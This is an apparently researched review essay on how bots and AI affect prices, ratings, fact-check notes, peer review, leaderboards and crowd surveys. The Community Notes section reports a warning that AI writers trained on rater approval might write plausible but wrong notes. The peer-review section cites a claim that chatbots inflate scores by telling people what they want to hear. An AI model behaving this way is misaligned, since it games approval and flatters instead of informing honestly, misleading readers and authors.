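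Some trading programs make trading cheaper by continually offering to buy and sell, which should encourage research, while others trade ahead of large investors and discourage it. The second effect seems to have been stronger in these samples, but the evidence on the mechanism is mixed. Gider and colleagues cite one study that found high-frequency trading raised large investors' costs in the United States and another that found no significant effect in Britain.

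They also found that informativeness fell more among big companies, where high-frequency traders are most active, while Yan found a larger effect among shares that are hard to trade. Both findings may be right if algorithms do more harm per trade in rarely traded shares but make many more trades in heavily traded ones, though neither study tests this.

All these stock-market studies predate the use of language models in trading. The programs they cover mostly reacted to prices and orders, so the results can't rule out that language models will make prices more informative by making research cheaper.

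### Whose judgment is a prediction-market price?

The two largest prediction markets are Kalshi, which the US government regulates, and Polymarket, which records its trades on a public blockchain. A contract on either pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 60 cents means roughly a 60% chance. Traders trade directly with one another. A *maker* posts an offer, and a *taker* accepts it.

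In *Prediction Market Accuracy: Crowd Wisdom or Informed Minority?* (2026), Roberto Gomez-Cram and three colleagues challenge the view, common in news reports, that these prices show what "the crowd" thinks. According to The Jerusalem Post, they analysed $13.76 billion of Polymarket trades by 1.72 million accounts on 98,906 events between 2023 and 2025. They compared each account's record with 10,000 simulations in which chance decided the results, and counted an account as skilled only if luck was an unlikely explanation for its profits. According to LeCompte's *Wisdom of a Few?* (2026), 3.1% of accounts were skilled traders and 0.1% were market makers, which earn money by posting offers.

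This small group was responsible for most price discovery. Its trades predicted both the next price movement and the final outcome, and prices came closer to the truth when the group made up more of the trading. The other accounts generated most of the volume, but Gomez-Cram writes in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* that "they don't improve accuracy and their losses fund the informed minority".

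The researchers classified accounts on one set of events and checked them on another, because it would be circular to call traders skilled for betting on the right outcomes and then use the same bets to show that skilled traders predict outcomes. Of the accounts classified as skilled in the first set, 44% were still skilled in the second, compared with about 10% in a similar test of mutual funds. Profit alone was a poor guide to skill, since only 12% of the biggest winners beat the simulations. Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026) are more doubtful about skill. In *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, they studied 588 million Polymarket trades and found that traders' performance persisted only modestly from month to month. They warn that even this persistence may come from which traders stayed in the sample.

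A few users also do most of the trading in Kalshi's election markets. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that people who had made more than 5,000 trades were 0.2% of users but accounted for 78.7% of the money traded. The 95% of users with 100 trades or fewer accounted for less than 7%. Users who traded only once lost an average of 56 cents per dollar.

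A prediction market price gives the most weight to whoever is willing to risk the most money, so it is not an average of beliefs. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026) describes a Kalshi market on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the 2026 Super Bowl. His stepson had mentioned the family's plans at a student fraternity, and members bet on what they had heard. The price of Yes fell from about 70 cents to 30, and Bezos did not attend. Because a few people knew the answer, the price became a better forecast but a worse measure of what most people following the question believed.

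The less informed majority still matters because, as in Grossman and Stiglitz's model, it gives informed traders someone to profit from. Bartlett and O'Hara found that takers paid too much for Yes contracts, particularly on questions about a single person or company. Makers in those markets won on 63.4% of contracts, gaining 16.34 cents each time, and lost 23.13 cents on each of the rest. Overall, they made about 1.9 cents per contract, even though some of their counterparties knew more than they did.

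Programs can follow informed traders too. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) notes that fast traders can spot possible insider bets on Polymarket's public ledger and copy them. This makes the price adjust faster, as reading order flow does in a stock market. Copying may deter informed traders less on Polymarket, however, because an insider who got the information for free will keep betting at a smaller profit, while a fund that had to pay for research might stop.

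### Tracing the "30%" figure

Articles about prediction markets often state that AI agents make up 30% of the market, but they differ on whether this means trades, volume or accounts. In January 2026, *The Great Prediction War* (Noda, 2026), a post on the blog of the blockchain company BlockEden, attributed over 30% of *trades* to AI agents. Two weeks later, *Prediction Markets Hit $5.9B* (Noda, 2026) attributed over 30% of *volume* to trading algorithms. In March, a CoinDesk article, *AI agents are quietly rewriting prediction market trading*, reported that more than 30% of Polymarket *wallets* (accounts) were using AI agents. It credited the analytics platform LayerHub but didn't explain the counting method, and most of the article is an interview with the head of a company that builds trading agents.

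Bots' shares of wallets, trades and money on Polymarket are very different quantities. Bitquery's *How much of Polymarket is bots?* (2026) measures them separately. Bitquery, which sells blockchain data, examined 1.65 billion trades by 2.35 million wallets from September 2025 to August 2026. It classed a wallet as machine-run if, in some month, it placed orders in all 24 hours of at least one day and typically waited less than a minute between orders. Only 0.5% of wallets met this test, but they accounted for 63% of trades and 28% of the money. A figure of 30% might be roughly right for money, but by this test it is about sixty times too high for wallets and much too low for trades.

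The test misses programs that pause or act slowly, so the true shares are probably higher. It also detects any automation, not just AI. It would flag a ten-line script that reposts the same offer all day but miss an AI agent that makes one well-researched bet a week.

Automation is heaviest in the bets that settle soonest:

| Time left until settlement | Money traded | Share from machine-run wallets |
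|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | $5.1 billion | 55.3% |
| 15 minutes to an hour | $1.4 billion | 31.1% |
| An hour to a day | $16.2 billion | 26.1% |
| A day to a week | $3.5 billion | 19.3% |
| Over a week | $3.9 billion | 16.2% |

Polymarket's price for an election months away therefore depends much less on these programs than its price for a five-minute bet on bitcoin does. But the share of matched money with a program on at least one side of the trade rose from about a quarter in September 2025 to 49% by August 2026.

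The ledger records only replacement, in which a program places the bet. Someone who asks a chatbot for a probability and then clicks "buy" looks the same as someone who estimated it alone. Reaction is also hard to see. Bitquery found that fewer than 4% of the wallets that first appeared in February 2026 were still trading six months later, but the records don't show whether losing to programs was one of the reasons people quit.

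### Do the bots know more?

In April 2026, Silverman, Popper and Patino calculated in Bloomberg's *Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains* that bots on Polymarket had made $131 million since the start of 2025, at everyone else's expense. They counted a wallet as a bot if it averaged at least 50 trades per active day or made at least 1,000 trades in total, a definition from the finance professor Joshua Della Vedova. Most bots lost money, but the group profited overall because 823 accounts made more than $100,000 each.

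The bots' profits don't seem to come from better forecasts. Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* summarises Della Vedova's analysis of 222 million trades, in which bots picked the winning side 49.9% of the time and ordinary traders 51.3%. The bots bought at better prices. A trader who buys at 50 cents and is right 55% of the time makes an average of five cents per contract, while one who buys at 85 cents and is right 80% of the time loses an average of five. On average, bots entered more than eight days before a market settled, compared with about three days for casual traders, and they more often waited for others to accept their offers.

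The percentage of winning picks is a poor measure of knowledge by itself. A trader who buys only 10-cent contracts and wins 20% of the time is usually wrong but clearly knows something that the market doesn't. Della Vedova therefore compares each group's win rate with the rate that prices implied, and no type of trader beat that benchmark. This result can still fit with the informed minority that Gomez-Cram and colleagues found, because they tested each account separately, while Della Vedova's "bots" category combines successful programs, failed ones and some very active human traders.

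In Bitquery's data, by contrast, machine-run wallets lost $0.5 million before fees and $2.8 million after them on markets that opened and settled between 11 and 19 August 2026. Other traders gained $0.8 million before fees but lost money after them. Nine days are too few to show that bots had stopped making money, and Bitquery's stricter definition leaves out many accounts that Bloomberg counted. In the CoinDesk article, the developer of Polystrat, an AI agent that bets on Polymarket for its owner, reports better results, with over 37% of its agents in profit, more than twice the share among people. That figure comes from the agent's seller and covers about a month of trading.

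### Pushing a price away from the truth

Some traders want to change a price instead of profiting from it. A campaign might buy its own candidate's contracts to make the candidate look like the favourite. In theory, this lets informed traders sell at an inflated price, and *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) cites evidence that would-be manipulators can make prices more accurate by attracting such traders. But for this to happen, someone has to know the price is wrong and think trading is worth the effort.

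Rasooly and Rozzi, in *How Manipulable Are Prediction Markets?* (2025), tested how long manipulation affects prices on Manifold, a play-money prediction market. They made trades that pushed prices in random directions in 817 markets, then tracked the prices hourly. The effects faded somewhat but were still visible after 60 days. Because the directions were random, new information about the events can't explain the difference between markets pushed up and markets pushed down. Markets with more traders, more volume or an outside source of probabilities were harder to move. Heavily traded markets on Polymarket or Kalshi may well correct faster, since their traders have real money at stake.

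But many real-money markets are small. In an analysis published in Asterisk (2026), the head of an AI forecasting company found that Kalshi's early markets on Covid cases and vaccinations averaged only about $8,000 in trades. The price in one implied a 3% chance that German cases would pass a certain level. A week later, the Omicron variant arrived and cases passed it. A program can easily watch thousands of neglected markets like this. It could correct or distort their prices, and few people would notice which it had done.

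A trader can also change the outcome they are betting on. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) studies Polymarket contracts on whether a cryptocurrency will rise or fall within a short period, sometimes just five minutes. Someone with a large bet that bitcoin will rise can profit by buying bitcoin just before the contract settles, if the winnings exceed the cost of moving its price. The paper finds signs of manipulation mainly in bitcoin contracts, which are the most heavily traded. Any accuracy test would count a successful bet of this kind as a correct forecast, even though the trader won by moving the price.

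### Checking the outcomes, identifying the traders

Prediction market contracts settle on known outcomes, so researchers can check whether those priced at 70 cents pay out about 70% of the time. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) analysed more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts in *Makers and Takers*. Prices were informative and became more accurate as markets approached their close, but cheap contracts paid out less often than their prices implied and expensive ones more often. A reader who knows about this bias can correct for it, so it reduces the information in prices less than a random error of the same size would.

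Some prices also compare well with professional forecasts. In *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets*, Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026) compared Kalshi's forecasts of inflation and interest rates with those from surveys and financial markets, and judged Kalshi's a valuable benchmark for researchers and policymakers. Gomez-Cram reports that the day before companies announced earnings, Polymarket correctly forecast 78% of outcomes and Wall Street analysts 62%. Traders bet on whether a company would beat the analysts' own consensus. Most large US companies usually do, so a fairer test would compare Polymarket with always predicting that the company will beat it.

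More trading doesn't guarantee more accuracy. The Asterisk analysis covered 6,797 Polymarket and Kalshi markets that its author considered potentially useful. Markets with higher volume were more accurate if they lasted at least 90 days, but the relationship was not significant for shorter ones. Accuracy improved until early 2025 and then stopped improving, but neither trend can be attributed to bots, because the questions and the traders were changing too. Much of the evidence also dates from when the markets were smaller. According to Gouker (2026), in *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood’s Q3 Earnings*, Kalshi traded about $142 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, ten times as much as the entire Polymarket sample that Gomez-Cram and colleagues studied.

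Researchers need to know which trades came from programs to measure how automation affects accuracy, and they rarely do. Brogaard and colleagues were an exception, because Nasdaq had marked the trades of 26 high-frequency firms for them. On Polymarket, one person may use several wallets and several people may share one, according to *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026). Small changes in the classification method can also have a large effect. When Bitquery classified wallets by the timing of the orders they placed, machines accounted for 28% of the money. The share rose to 44% when it instead used the timing of completed trades, which can continue while the owner of a large order is asleep.

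## Field evidence from ratings, online votes, peer review and AI leaderboards

Correcting an inflated rating earns nobody a profit, unlike correcting a mispriced contract in a prediction market, so the error can last until the site's operators find it. Researchers also can't score ratings against an outcome, as they can with market prices, because no later event shows how many stars a restaurant deserved. They need substitutes, such as an experiment that alters some votes at random or a second group of people who judge the same items.

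### One artificial vote

Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, describes a field experiment he ran with Lev Muchnik and Sinan Aral on a news site where users vote comments up or down. The researchers gave randomly chosen comments one artificial first vote and left others alone. According to MIT News, the experiment lasted five months and covered 101,281 comments. Because the choice was random, the groups were equally good on average, so a lasting difference between their ratings had to come from the artificial vote. This let the researchers measure the distortion without knowing how good any comment was.

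The next person to see a comment with an artificial up-vote was 32% more likely to vote it up, which would raise a 5% chance to 6.6%. These comments ended up with ratings 25% higher on average. An artificial down-vote attracted some further down-votes, but it also prompted other users to defend the comment by voting it up, and the two reactions roughly cancelled out. Duncan Watts, who studies social influence, suggested that the asymmetry might come from a general habit of positive voting on this site. Herding appeared under politics, business, and culture and society, but not under economics, IT or general news.

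An early up-vote could raise later ratings by changing people's opinions or by attracting people who tend to vote up anyway. Taylor and his colleagues followed the same users over time to separate these explanations. They found little sign that the artificial votes attracted a different type of voter, and concluded that changed opinions were at least part of the effect.

The earlier calculation for a mixed crowd assumed that people answer independently of the copies. Herding breaks that assumption, because a program that votes early also influences later voters. Suppose a comment would have finished with a rating of 8, but an artificial up-vote sways other users and their votes alone bring it to 10. Deleting the artificial vote would still leave the rating at 10, and identity checks wouldn't find the extra votes because real people cast them.

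### Digg's open votes

Digg, a community site where users vote on links, reopened to the public in January 2026 and closed two months later. According to its chief executive, Justin Mezzell, quoted in 9to5Mac's *Digg shuts down two months after highly anticipated return*, spammers had noticed that Google still gave weight to links from Digg, and automated accounts arrived within hours of the launch. The company banned tens of thousands of accounts and used its own and outside vendors' detection tools, but Mezzell wrote that "none of it was enough". He argued that a community site has lost its foundation if its votes and comments can't be trusted.

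The number of accounts Digg banned doesn't show what share of its votes came from programs, and the company had a reason to stress outside causes when explaining why the site closed. But the votes could become hard to use even if most of them were real. If a link has 200 votes and anywhere from 10 to 150 of them might come from programs, a reader learns little from the total, even if only 10 actually do.

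The site returned in May in a different form. Engadget's *Digg is back again, this time to aggregate AI news* reports that it now follows 1,000 people in AI research, investing and media, chosen by their connections on X. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is at the top of the list. A spammer can't join this panel by opening an account, but the site now measures what 1,000 prominent people pay attention to instead of what its users find worth reading, which the old Digg was meant to measure.

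### Bought reviews on Amazon

Sellers distorted product ratings long before chatbots could write reviews. For *The Market for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021) sent research assistants into private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruit reviewers. A recruit buys the product, usually waits about ten days to post a five-star review, and then gets the price back through PayPal. Sellers also offered a commission, averaging $6.24, for about 15% of the products. Amazon labels such a review a "verified purchase" because the recruit did buy the product.

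Over nine months, the researchers found about 1,500 products whose sellers were buying reviews. These products already averaged 4.4 stars, slightly more than their competitors, so shoppers could not have identified them by looking for low ratings. Once the sellers began recruiting reviewers, the number of new reviews per week roughly doubled and the average new rating rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars. The rise in ratings disappeared within two to four weeks. After the sellers stopped recruiting, new ratings fell below their starting level and the share of one-star reviews grew.

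The later ratings fit deception better than advertising, even though they are an imperfect measure of harm, since a customer who was promised an excellent product may judge an average one more harshly. In theory, bought reviews could make ratings more informative. A good product with no reviews has trouble attracting its first customers, and if mainly good sellers bought reviews to get past this stage, inflated ratings would point shoppers towards good products, as advertising can. Later customers should then have been satisfied, but many left one star and complained about quality, including for new products.

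He and colleagues also worked out why poor products have more to gain. Let m be the seller's margin, the share of the price left after production costs. In product categories where Amazon takes 8% of the price, and where the seller pays no extra commission to the reviewer, a bought review pays for itself if it brings in at least this many additional sales:

break-even sales = (1.175 − m) / (m − 0.08)

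Suppose two similar gadgets each sell for $25, but one costs $15 to make and the other, which is better, costs $20. Their margins are 40% and 20%. The seller of the worse gadget needs 2.4 extra sales to cover the cost of a bought review, while the seller of the better one needs 8.1. The seller of the worse gadget can therefore afford to buy more positive reviews.

Amazon deleted about 43% of the reviews on products whose sellers had bought reviews. The deleted reviews averaged 4.65 stars and the surviving ones 4.24, which suggests that Amazon was mostly removing the purchased ones. But the deleted reviews had stayed up for more than 100 days on average, while most campaigns to recruit reviewers lasted less than a month, so many customers had already relied on the ratings by the time Amazon corrected them.

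Sellers often cut prices or advertised while they were buying reviews, which makes it hard to tell how much the reviews contributed to sales. To help separate these effects, the researchers used an unusually large round of review deletions in March 2020. They compared 74 products whose sellers had started buying reviews around that time, and so gained few lasting ones, with 1,307 whose sellers had started at other times. The comparison showed that bought reviews increased sales.

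People wrote these reviews, but the costs suggest what automation might change. The seller mostly pays for the goods and fees, so a chatbot that drafts the text saves the reviewer some time but doesn't make a verified purchase much cheaper. On sites that accept reviews from anyone, writing the text is a larger part of the work, so automation could reduce the cost of a fake review to almost nothing.

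Fake reviews can also make shoppers distrust all ratings, so that they learn less from the accurate ratings of honest sellers. *Misinformation and Mistrust*, a study of the same marketplace, separates this distrust from the false impression that a fake review gives of one product.

### Notes that AI writes and people rate

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, divides the work between people and machines. Contributors write short notes that correct or add context to posts, and other contributors rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with one another both find it helpful. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the formula that the system fits to the ratings:

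predicted rating = μ + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

Here μ is a general baseline. The system estimates everything on the right-hand side from past ratings, without asking anyone about their politics. It explains as much of the ratings as it can with the viewpoint term, and the note's helpfulness score is the approval left over.

Suppose the baseline is 0.5, all raters are equally lenient, and their viewpoints are either +1 or −1. Everyone on the +1 side rates note A as helpful (1), and everyone on the −1 side rates it as unhelpful (0). Note B gets an average of 0.8 from each side. If 80% of the raters are on the +1 side, both notes average 0.8 overall. But the formula explains note A's ratings entirely by viewpoint (0.5 + 0.5 on one side and 0.5 − 0.5 on the other), so its helpfulness score is 0, while note B's is 0.3. More raters from the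 +1 side would raise note A's average but not its helpfulness score.

Since September 2025, outside developers have been able to connect AI programs that write Community Notes, but only people can rate the notes. An early count by Columbia University's Tow Center, reported in Columbia Journalism Review, found that eight AI accounts were writing 5% to 10% of the notes visible to the public each day. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of them, according to the news site Indicator. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on the feature, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that their own AI writer alone produced 52% in June.

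Raters seem to like AI-written Community Notes. The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* analysed 423,915 notes written between September 2025 and March 2026. X displayed 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones. Most notes of both kinds never received a verdict, often because too few people had rated them. Among those that did, raters approved 88.8% of the AI notes and 68.5% of the human ones.

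That comparison reflects both the quality of the writing and the choice of posts. AI writers work from lists of posts that users have already flagged, whereas people can write about any post. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. This time X displayed a larger share of the human notes, 18.0% against 13.1%. But human notes usually appeared first and collected a median of 51 ratings, compared with 22 for the AI notes, and the system pulls the helpfulness scores of notes with few ratings towards zero.

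Li and Bakker therefore looked at individual ratings, allowing for differences between raters and between notes. On a scale from 0 to 1, AI notes scored about 0.10 higher than human notes among neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning ones. They also recalculated the helpfulness scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. On this measure, AI notes scored 0.21 and human notes 0.18, a small but statistically significant difference. Raters judged the AI notes at least as helpful as the human ones, but the gap was much smaller than R Street's display rates suggest.

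All of these studies measure success by people's ratings, and people can rate a note as helpful even if it is inaccurate. Li and colleagues warned that AI writers trained to earn high ratings might learn to write notes that sound neutral and well-sourced but are wrong. In the writer that Miller and colleagues describe, one of the two writing models was trained on what people had previously found helpful, and further models discard drafts that raters would probably reject. The writer even deletes some published notes after three or four discouraging ratings. This saves volunteers' time, since its notes use only 22% of all ratings. But optimising for raters' approval gives the writer no incentive to avoid errors that raters tend to miss, and requiring agreement across viewpoints won't help if both sides share the same misconception.

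It is also unclear how many of the AI notes people would have written themselves. In June 2026, 42% of the posts with a visible note had no human note. Miller and colleagues infer that people saw the AI note and felt no need to write another, and they describe AI writing as an addition to human work. But their AI writer was first on 60% of the posts where both it and someone else left a note, so some people might have written a note if the AI had not done so first. The number of visible notes per day rose by 86% after AI writers joined, which suggests that many of the AI notes were additional. R Street found that human output stayed roughly stable through March. Indicator reports that the number of people writing at least one note a month fell by 8.4% in 2025, but AI writers were present for only the last four months of that year and wrote few notes at first.

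Human raters can reject bad notes, but they can't approve notes that haven't been written. When one system writes half of the visible notes, coverage of the topics and languages it neglects depends increasingly on the remaining human writers. In June, 30% of the posts that ended up with a visible note still had notes only from human writers.

### AI-written reviews at AI conferences

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major AI conference, publishes its peer reviews, which makes it a convenient place to look for AI use. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026) counts 150,634 ICLR reviews of 38,256 papers between 2024 and 2026, about four per paper.

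Scores were noisy before chatbots became common. In 2021, another AI conference, NeurIPS, had two committees assess some of the same papers. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) reports that their average scores correlated at 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 afterwards. If the committees' errors were unrelated, this correlation is the share of the variation in scores that reflects something both committees saw in the papers, and the rest, more than 40%, was noise.

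The same paper cites two early estimates of AI use. Liang and colleagues (2024) estimated the amount of review text that language models had substantially modified at four venues, including ICLR 2024. Latona and colleagues estimated how many ICLR 2024 reviews were AI-assisted. For ICLR 2026, the best-known figures come from Pangram, a company that sells AI-text detectors.

| Estimate | Reviews covered | What was counted | Share |
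|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Four venues, including ICLR 2024 | Text that AI substantially modified | 6.5–16.9% of text |
| Latona and colleagues | ICLR 2024 | Reviews written with AI assistance | At least 15.8% of reviews |
| Pangram | ICLR 2026 | Fully AI-generated reviews | 21% of reviews |
| Pangram | ICLR 2026 | Reviews with any AI involvement | Over half of reviews |

The rows count different things, so they don't give a growth rate. Pangram has a commercial interest, but it also checked for false alarms by running its detector on reviews from ICLR 2022, before ChatGPT existed. It reports that the detector never confused fully human text with fully AI-generated text. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) examined 58 ICLR 2026 reviews that authors had accused of being AI-generated. Pangram's detector classified 86% of them as fully AI-generated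 and 3% as fully human. This is evidence of the detector's accuracy only if the authors relied on their own reading, and some of them may have used a detector.

If 21% of reviews were fully AI-generated and spread at random, about 61% of papers with four reviews would have at least one, and about 20% would have two or more. Papers with two or more are the greater worry because reviewers who use similar chatbots may miss the same flaw. *Stop Automating Peer Review* found that AI reviews resembled one another more than human reviews did, including in their lists of weaknesses and questions.

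### Polished wording and borrowed judgment

A text detector can't show whether a person or a chatbot decided a review's score. One reviewer might spend a day checking a proof, write rough notes in a second language and ask a chatbot to turn them into good English. Another might upload the paper, accept the chatbot's verdict and rewrite it by hand. Only the first review would look AI-written, even though a person made the judgment in it. Liang and colleagues found more AI-modified text in reviews from people who reported low confidence. Some of them may have relied on a chatbot because they didn't understand the paper, but the text alone can't show this.

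Review scores give some indirect evidence that AI does more than improve the wording of reviews. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* cites a 2026 finding that scores in fully generated reviews cluster together and do not distinguish between papers of different quality. If AI only improved the wording, reviews with AI text should separate good papers from bad ones about as well as other reviews do. However, careless reviewers may be both more likely to use a chatbot and worse at judging papers without one.

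AI-assisted reviews also tend to be slightly more generous. In *The AI Review Lottery*, Latona and colleagues compared pairs of reviews and found that the AI-assisted one gave the higher score in 53.4% of pairs. They also linked AI-assisted reviews to higher acceptance rates. At ICLR 2026, fully human reviews gave an average score of about 4.1 and fully AI-generated ones 4.4, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). Pangram attributes the gap to chatbots' tendency to tell people what they want to hear, but it could also arise if lenient reviewers use chatbots more. With a gap of that size, replacing one of a paper's four reviews with an AI-generated one would raise its average by less than 0.1, which matters only for papers near the borderline.

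A generous review may also influence the other reviewers. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* cites an analysis of ICLR 2024 and 2025 in which 21.0% of reviewers raised their scores during discussion and 1.4% lowered them. In a sample of reviews that authors had answered, 62.8% of scores below their submission's average rose, compared with 20.2% of those above it. Good answers may have persuaded the critics, but if reviewers were partly moving towards one another, as voters did in the comment experiment, an inflated AI score could pull up the human ones.

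### Do human scores carry more information?

*Stop Automating Peer Review* compared how well human and AI reviews predicted acceptance for 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers that had at least one of each. In random pairs of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher average human score about 82% of the time, but the higher AI score only 71% of the time, counting ties as half. Human scores still did better among papers with at least two reviews of each type, so averaging more human reviews doesn't fully explain the gap.

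Acceptance is a poor measure of quality here, though, because the people who decided had read these reviews. If they recognised the AI-generated reviews and gave them less weight, human scores would predict acceptance better even if AI scores were equally accurate. The same problem affects the finding that all the reviews together predicted acceptance best, at 88%. After a security incident, ICLR also reset the 2026 scores to their values before the authors' replies, so the scores don't include what reviewers learned in discussion.

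Comparing two committees, as NeurIPS did, avoids treating the conference's decisions as the correct answers, but AI would make that test misleading. Suppose each committee's average score is half human judgment and half the verdict of the same chatbot, and that the verdict varies as much as the human scores but is unrelated to quality. If the human parts correlate at 0.575, the combined scores correlate at 0.79. The committees agree more, yet the share of the variation that comes from the human reviewers' common view of the papers falls from 57.5% to 29%. A real chatbot's verdict would partly reflect quality, so the loss would be smaller. Still, a conference that repeated the experiment today could not treat greater agreement as proof of better reviewing.

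### How conferences have responded

ICLR 2026 made reviewers responsible for whatever they submit. According to *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*, reviewers whose reports contain false claims, invented references or other signs of careless AI use risk having their own papers rejected without review. Authors can report such reviews confidentially, and senior organisers examine them. Peer review mostly lacks such penalties. This one works best against errors that someone can prove, such as a reference to a paper that doesn't exist, so a reviewer who copies a plausible but mistaken verdict runs little risk.

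Other experiments kept human and machine contributions distinguishable. At ICLR 2025, organisers randomly chose more than 20,000 reviews to receive feedback from a language model. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* reports that 27% of the reviewers who received it updated their reviews. The reviewers had formed a judgment before they saw the feedback, so it could improve their reviews with less risk of replacing their opinion.

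The AAAI conference instead added AI reviews openly in its pilot for 2026. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a system that produced all of them in less than a day, using web search and coding tools. A survey of authors, reviewers and organisers received 5,834 responses, and respondents preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. The survey was optional, and it measured opinions of the reviews, not how many of the reported errors were real. But readers knew which reviews came from AI, so they could decide how much weight to give them, which they can't do when a reviewer submits an AI verdict under their own name.

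### Turning pairwise votes into a leaderboard

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, turns its visitors' votes on pairs of anonymous answers into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula, which reward models also use. The scores are on the chess rating scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Arena uses the scores that make the recorded votes most probable, counting a tie as half a win for each model. If model A beats model B in 64% of their contests, the best fit puts A about 100 points ahead. If B also beats model C 64% of the time, A is about 200 points ahead of C, and the formula predicts that A would beat C 76% of the time, even if visitors had never compared the two. This lets Arena rank more than a hundred models without comparing every pair equally often. But the formula assumes that one number describes each model, so if visitors prefer A for poems and C for code, the ranking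 depends on how many of each they request.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, tested how easily dishonest votes could change Chatbot Arena's ranking. They worked offline with about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models, which left the real leaderboard unaffected. Adding a few hundred votes was enough to improve a model's position. In one simulation, about 27,000 ordinary new votes moved a small model up by one place, while rigged voting moved it up by 15.

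A few hundred votes are less than 0.1% of 1.7 million, far below the shares that would reverse most majorities in a poll, but rough arithmetic shows how they can still raise a model's rank. If the votes were spread evenly across the 129 models, each model would have taken part in about 26,000 contests. For a model that wins half of them against equally strong opponents, 300 extra wins would add about four points to its rating. If the models' ratings were spread evenly over 500 points, neighbours would also be about four points apart, so the extra wins would be enough to gain a place.

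But a four-point lead means the higher model wins only 50.6% of the time. The added votes barely change the estimate of what visitors prefer, which is the signal's target, but they can change the order of the models. The scores and their margins of error are therefore more informative than the ranks, especially for models with similar scores. Developers still have reason to care about rank, since a high position is good publicity.

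Min and colleagues told Arena's operators about the weakness in September 2024. The site already looked for bots and unusual voting patterns, discarded votes when an answer revealed which model had written it, and could limit the number of votes per day from one internet address. The researchers tested several defences in simulations and concluded that stronger ones were needed. These measures target organised cheating, not visitors who ask another chatbot which answer to prefer.

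## Field evidence from crowd labelling and online surveys

Researchers and AI developers get many of their labels and survey answers from websites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) and Prolific, where people do short tasks for small payments. Estimates of how many of these answers involve AI range from under 1% to almost half, largely because they count different things. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of AI involvement. In the first, a person asks a chatbot for help with an answer. In the second, someone with a link to a survey sends an agent to fill it in. In the third, an agent holds an account in a managed panel, a pool of registered respondents whom a company vets and invites, and answers one survey after another without anyone noticing. Getting an agent through one questionnaire is much easier than keeping it in a panel that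 checks identities, devices and past behaviour, so evidence that agents can complete a questionnaire does not show that they can remain in a panel undetected.

### Help with written answers

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid 44 MTurk workers $1 per summary to condense medical abstracts into about 100 words. They trained a classifier to tell ChatGPT's summaries from human-written ones from an earlier study, then applied it to the 46 new summaries. It labelled 46% of them as AI-written at the usual threshold and 33% at a much stricter one. Because the sample was so small, the 95% confidence intervals for these estimates together range from 20% to 61%.

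A month later the team repeated the task on Prolific with more people. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) estimates that about a third of 168 workers used AI when the instructions didn't mention it. The study appeared in a journal in 2025, but the data are from July 2023. The researchers then randomly assigned 720 other workers to different versions of the task. When workers were neither asked to avoid AI nor hindered from using it, the estimate was 27.6%. It fell to 15.9% when the instructions directly asked them not to use AI and showed the abstract as an image to prevent copying.

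The request seems to have changed what workers admitted more than what they did. On its own, it lowered the classifier's estimate of AI use only from 27.6% to 24.0%, while the share of workers who admitted using ChatGPT fell from 15.8% to 3.0%. These figures are rough because each version had only about 80 workers. But of the 31 workers whose summaries showed they had used ChatGPT, for example by including parts of its web page, only 11 admitted it. A survey that forbids AI and then asks about it will probably undercount its use.

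In 2024, 34.3% of a Prolific sample said they had used AI to answer open-ended survey questions (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025, *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*). According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, Zhang, Xu and Alvero surveyed about 800 people and promised that admitting AI use would not affect their eligibility for future studies. That promise may have made people more candid. About a quarter of the sample said they used AI sometimes, and fewer than 10% said they used it very often. The most common reason was to get help expressing their thoughts.

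The 34.3% is the share of respondents who have used AI, and the share of answers written with its help could be much lower. For example, if 25% of respondents use AI on one open question in five and another 9% use it on four in five, then 34% of respondents have used AI, but it helped with only about 12% of the answers.

A newer figure is lower, though it comes from studies that tried to deter AI use. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* analysed the keystrokes of 928 Prolific participants between May and July 2025. About 9% typed in ways consistent with AI-assisted or outsourced answers.

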